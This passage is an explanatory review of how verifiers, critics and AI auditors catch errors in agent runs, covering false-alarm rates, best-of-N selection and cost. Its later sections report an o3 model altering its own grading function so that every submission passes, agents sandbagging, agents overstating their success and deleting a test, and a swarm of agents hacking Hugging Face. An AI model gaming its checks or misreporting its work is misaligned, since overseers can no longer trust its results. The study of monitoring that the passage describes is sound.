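That can't be the whole explanation, because an accurate critic would rarely interrupt a run that was about to succeed. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25.5 points out of 64, so the critic probably interrupted at least 40% of the runs that would have succeeded. One reason may be that a detector that checks each step can make a mistake at any of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 40% of sound ten-step runs. The critic may also have been less accurate at the first steps than its overall score suggests. On HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B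 solved 49% of tasks when interrupted at random steps and 51% when the critic, at the same cutoff, interrupted it equally often.

Even a perfect critic, one that interrupted only runs that would otherwise have failed, would have raised success on HotpotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. Letting each agent finish two attempts and always choosing the better one would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points. This takes twice the computation, but it can't disrupt a run in progress.

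### Choosing among finished attempts

The strongest published result for Scout comes from this kind of selection, called best-of-N. Scout reads every attempt at a task, and the system keeps the one Scout rates most likely to be correct. Rahman and colleagues used existing runs from Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), who had built their own verifier. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 had attempted each of the 89 tasks five times. In SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had each attempted almost every issue once.

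| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.8% | about 76.1% |
| By Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| By Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| By Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The random-choice figure for SWE-bench Verified is the average of the three models' single-attempt scores. Each Gemini model did slightly worse than random choice on one of the two benchmarks.

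The fair comparisons for Scout's 90.2% are with random choice and with other selectors choosing from the same attempts. Rahman and colleagues also compare it with the 81.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each reach in a single attempt, and present this as a small verifier beating far larger agents. That comparison is uneven because Claude Opus 4.6 produced all the attempts Scout chose from, at about five times the cost of one attempt. GPT-5.4 would probably also do better with five attempts and a good selector.

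On that basis, Scout leads the best Gemini verifier by 5.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. These gaps amount to about five tasks out of 89 and three issues out of 500. The second is negligible, and the first could still be luck. (No whole number of tasks out of 89 gives exactly 90.2%, so that figure may be an average.)

Another baseline is the best possible selector, which picks a successful attempt whenever there is one. The full paper on the earlier verifier, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports this for two similar sets of runs:

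| Attempts | Random choice | Their verifier | Best possible | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

If the best possible result for Scout's attempts was about the same, Scout closed around 80% of the gap on Terminal-Bench but only 23% on SWE-bench Verified. Rahman and colleagues suggest that Scout did better on terminal tasks because most of its training runs came from them. But those runs also came from Terminal-Bench, and the researchers don't mention excluding runs on the 89 test tasks, so Scout may have learned where agents go wrong on these particular tasks. On BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark not used in its training, choosing among 16 attempts with Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

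The benchmark also had faults. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released a corrected version with changes to 28 tasks. Some had instructions that didn't match their tests, and eight didn't provide enough resources for every valid approach to finish reliably. Nobody has published Scout's results on the corrected tasks.

### A better way to ask a general-purpose model

Rahman and colleagues don't explain how the Gemini models ranked the attempts, and the ranking method may account for part of Scout's lead over them. On the same Terminal-Bench attempts, Kwok and colleagues' verifier reached 86.4% without any training, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

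Their method changes how the model gives its score. An ordinary judge rates an attempt from 1 to 5, say, and the system uses the most likely rating. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of deserving a 5 and a 40% chance of deserving a 4, and gives another attempt 90% and 10%. Both get a 5, and the judge can't choose between them. Kwok and colleagues use the average weighted by probability instead, which is 4.6 for the first attempt and 4.9 for the second:

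$$R = \sum_{g} p(g)\, g$$

Kwok and colleagues also use a 20-level scale, score three criteria separately and repeat each scoring several times. In their tests, an ordinary judge gave tied scores to 26.7% of pairs of Terminal-Bench runs. The weighted score never tied, and after 16 repetitions it ranked the successful run higher 77.5% of the time.

One of their examples is a task to speed up a database query. Both agents produced a faster query, but only one waited five minutes for the original to finish and compared the results. In 100 trials, an ordinary judge rated the run that made this comparison higher 12 times and tied 88 times. The weighted score on the longer scale was higher for that run 77 times and for the other run 23 times, so most of the improvement came from breaking ties, though some were broken the wrong way. The example is awkward because Terminal-Bench later corrected this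 task, whose instructions asked for one dialect of the query language while its tests expected another.

The method also takes many calls to the model. With three criteria and the eight repetitions used in the main tests, each comparison of two attempts requires 24 scorings. Choosing among five attempts takes about ten comparisons, so the total is over 200 scorings per task. Scout scores only five runs and is a much smaller model.

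### Rewriting a message or calling a person

Selection isn't always possible. An airline's agent can't cancel a customer's booking five times and keep the best attempt. In such cases a detector has to judge each action before it takes effect.

*Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents* (Huang and Mueller, 2025) tests this on Tau²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Huang and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells the detector they used, the Trustworthy Language Model. The detector gives each of the agent's messages and tool calls a trust score, which is meant to reflect uncertainty from both ambiguity in the situation and gaps in the model's knowledge. The article doesn't give the formula. By default, the detector uses GPT-4.1-mini to calculate the score, whichever model runs the agent.

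The researchers tried two responses to a low trust score. In the first, a human employee takes over the conversation. In the second, the agent rewrites the message after seeing its first version, a warning and the detector's explanation. The system uses the new version only if it scores higher. In one example, the agent tried to look up several orders at once, although its instructions allowed only one tool call at a time. The detector flagged this, and the revised message contained a single call.

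Huang and Mueller report that these responses cut the agent's failure rate by up to 50%. But when a person takes over a conversation, it no longer counts toward that rate, so the rate can fall while the agent helps fewer customers. Suppose an agent handles 80 of 100 conversations correctly, and the system passes 30 to a person, including 13 of the 20 that would have failed. The agent then fails in 7 of the remaining 70. Its failure rate drops from 20% to 10%, but it now handles only 63 conversations correctly. The company also needs staff for the other 30, 17 of which the agent would have handled correctly.

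Rewriting is the harder test because the agent still has to finish the task. The researchers report higher success in all three areas with GPT-5 as the agent, whereas Vasudev and colleagues' agents usually did worse or no better after an interruption. One likely reason for the difference is that Cleanlab's system chooses between two versions and can keep the original, so a false alarm does less harm. The content of the feedback probably matters less than this choice. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, success on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B but fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1.

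In the Cleanlab test, the agent never reviewed its own messages without the detector, so the test doesn't show that the detector is better than a self-check. In a second setting, GPT-4.1-mini acted as the agent and also produced the trust score, an arrangement close to a self-check in a separate context. An independent test with an ordinary self-check as the baseline would be more informative.

### Throwing away runs before training

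A false alarm costs least when the only consequence is one fewer example to learn from. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, describe how Microsoft uses verifiers to select training data for small models that operate a web browser. An agent built on GPT-5.4 attempts each task, and its run enters the training data only if it passes three checks:

- The correctness check asks whether the agent did what the user wanted. On live websites, an ensemble of LLM judges writes a rubric for the task and scores the run against it, and the run must reach 0.8 out of 1. On simulated websites, the system compares the database before and after the run, and an LLM judges whether the changes match the task. If the task was only to find information, the system compares the answer with a stored one.
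- The efficiency check looks for loops and unnecessary clicks. An LLM judge rates the run from 1 to 5, and it needs at least a 4.
- The third check concerns points where the agent should have stopped to consult the user, either for permission to do something irreversible or for missing information. It rejects a run if the agent bought something without approval, for instance.

These checks catch different problems. An agent may invent a customer's phone number but otherwise complete a form quickly and correctly, and only the third check is designed to catch the invented number. An agent that makes up a result without visiting the right page may look efficient, so the correctness check has to catch it.

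Requiring all three passes means the system will discard some good runs. That would be a serious drawback in a customer service system, but here the agent can attempt more tasks. Microsoft's previous version of this process produced verified runs for about $1 per task.

Awadallah and colleagues consider the database comparison more reliable than the judges' rubric, and prefer simulated websites when a task can be done on one. They don't report how many faulty runs pass each check, or how the trained model performs without one of them. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 63.4% of the tasks on one browsing benchmark, compared with 34.1% for its 7-billion-parameter predecessor, but the improvement can't be credited to the verifiers alone because the training tasks, the agent and the base model had also changed.

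### How many alarms a reviewer would see

When a person reviews every alarm, the number of false alarms can matter more than the share of errors caught. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson tested general-purpose models as auditors of agents' logs (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*). The logs came from METR, a research organisation whose staff had labelled cases of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and sandbagging (hiding an ability). Neither is a hallucination in itself, though an agent that cheats and then reports success is also making a false claim.

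The auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused the task. With a cutoff that flagged 5% of the logs without misbehavior, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had altered the function that graded it so that every submission would pass, and all the auditors noticed. Researchers had produced most of the sandbagging by telling a model to do badly and then removing the instruction from its reasoning.

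*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' news report on the study, puts GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking at 98% and mentions 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio corresponds to misconduct in about 3% of logs.

This is a realistic level. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents seriously overstated their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test that it couldn't convert. The table applies the accuracy of several checks to 10,000 runs, 200 of which contain an error:

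| Check | Faulty runs caught | Sound runs flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 looking for reward hacking in logs | 98% | 5% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| Terminal agents checking their own first solutions | 61% | 10% | 122 | 980 | 11% |
| SWE-CRITIX reading coding runs | 64% | 15% | 128 | 1,470 | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 judging software runs | 82% | 55% | 164 | 5,390 | 3% |

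These checks looked for different errors in different runs, so the table can't be used to rank them. Its figures also depend on the checks staying as accurate when errors are rare. Even the first check, which is accurate by the standards of this field, would raise more than two false alarms for every real one. It would have to flag only 2% of the sound runs for half of its alarms to be real, and only about 0.2% for nine in ten to be real.

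Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. Such an estimate can correct for false alarms. If a check catches a share *r* of faulty runs, flags a share *f* of sound ones and flags a share *q* overall, the base rate is

$$b = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

In the first row, *q* is 686 out of 10,000, and the formula gives the correct 2%. However, the result is sensitive to *f* when errors are rare. If the auditor flags 5% of sound runs but its operators believe it flags 4%, they will estimate a base rate of 3% instead of 2%. To measure *f*, they therefore need a large sample of runs that people have confirmed to be sound, ideally from the same kind of work.

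### Cost and delay

None of these studies measured the cost of a small detector, a frontier judge and a self-check on the same agent runs, so the available figures allow only a rough comparison. On single answers, Li and colleagues' SAPLMA probe, a small detector, was almost 40 times as fast as asking the model to judge its own answers.

Frontier judges can be expensive on long runs. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, or about $300 per transcript, although the models also had other files to examine. METR still warned that its analysis might contain errors it hadn't caught, and it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose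 transcript it was reading. Shorter reviews cost much less, and GPT-5.6 Sol's single-pass judging in the TRAIL test cost $405 in total.

An agent that checks its own work already has the run in its context, so it doesn't need to load the record into a second model. Testing takes extra steps, but Luo and colleagues' agents took those steps anyway, so a separate detector usually adds to this work instead of replacing it.

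The acceptable delay depends on how the verdict is used. An auditor can read logs overnight, but a detector that has to block a tool call keeps the agent waiting at every step. Vasudev and colleagues chose their 0.6-billion-parameter critic for this reason, and Huang and Mueller used GPT-4.1-mini to keep delay and cost low. A small detector can also be as accurate as a larger one. Vasudev and colleagues trained four versions of a 14-billion-parameter critic, and the best had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the small one. The extra size probably didn't help because the training data covered too few kinds of task.
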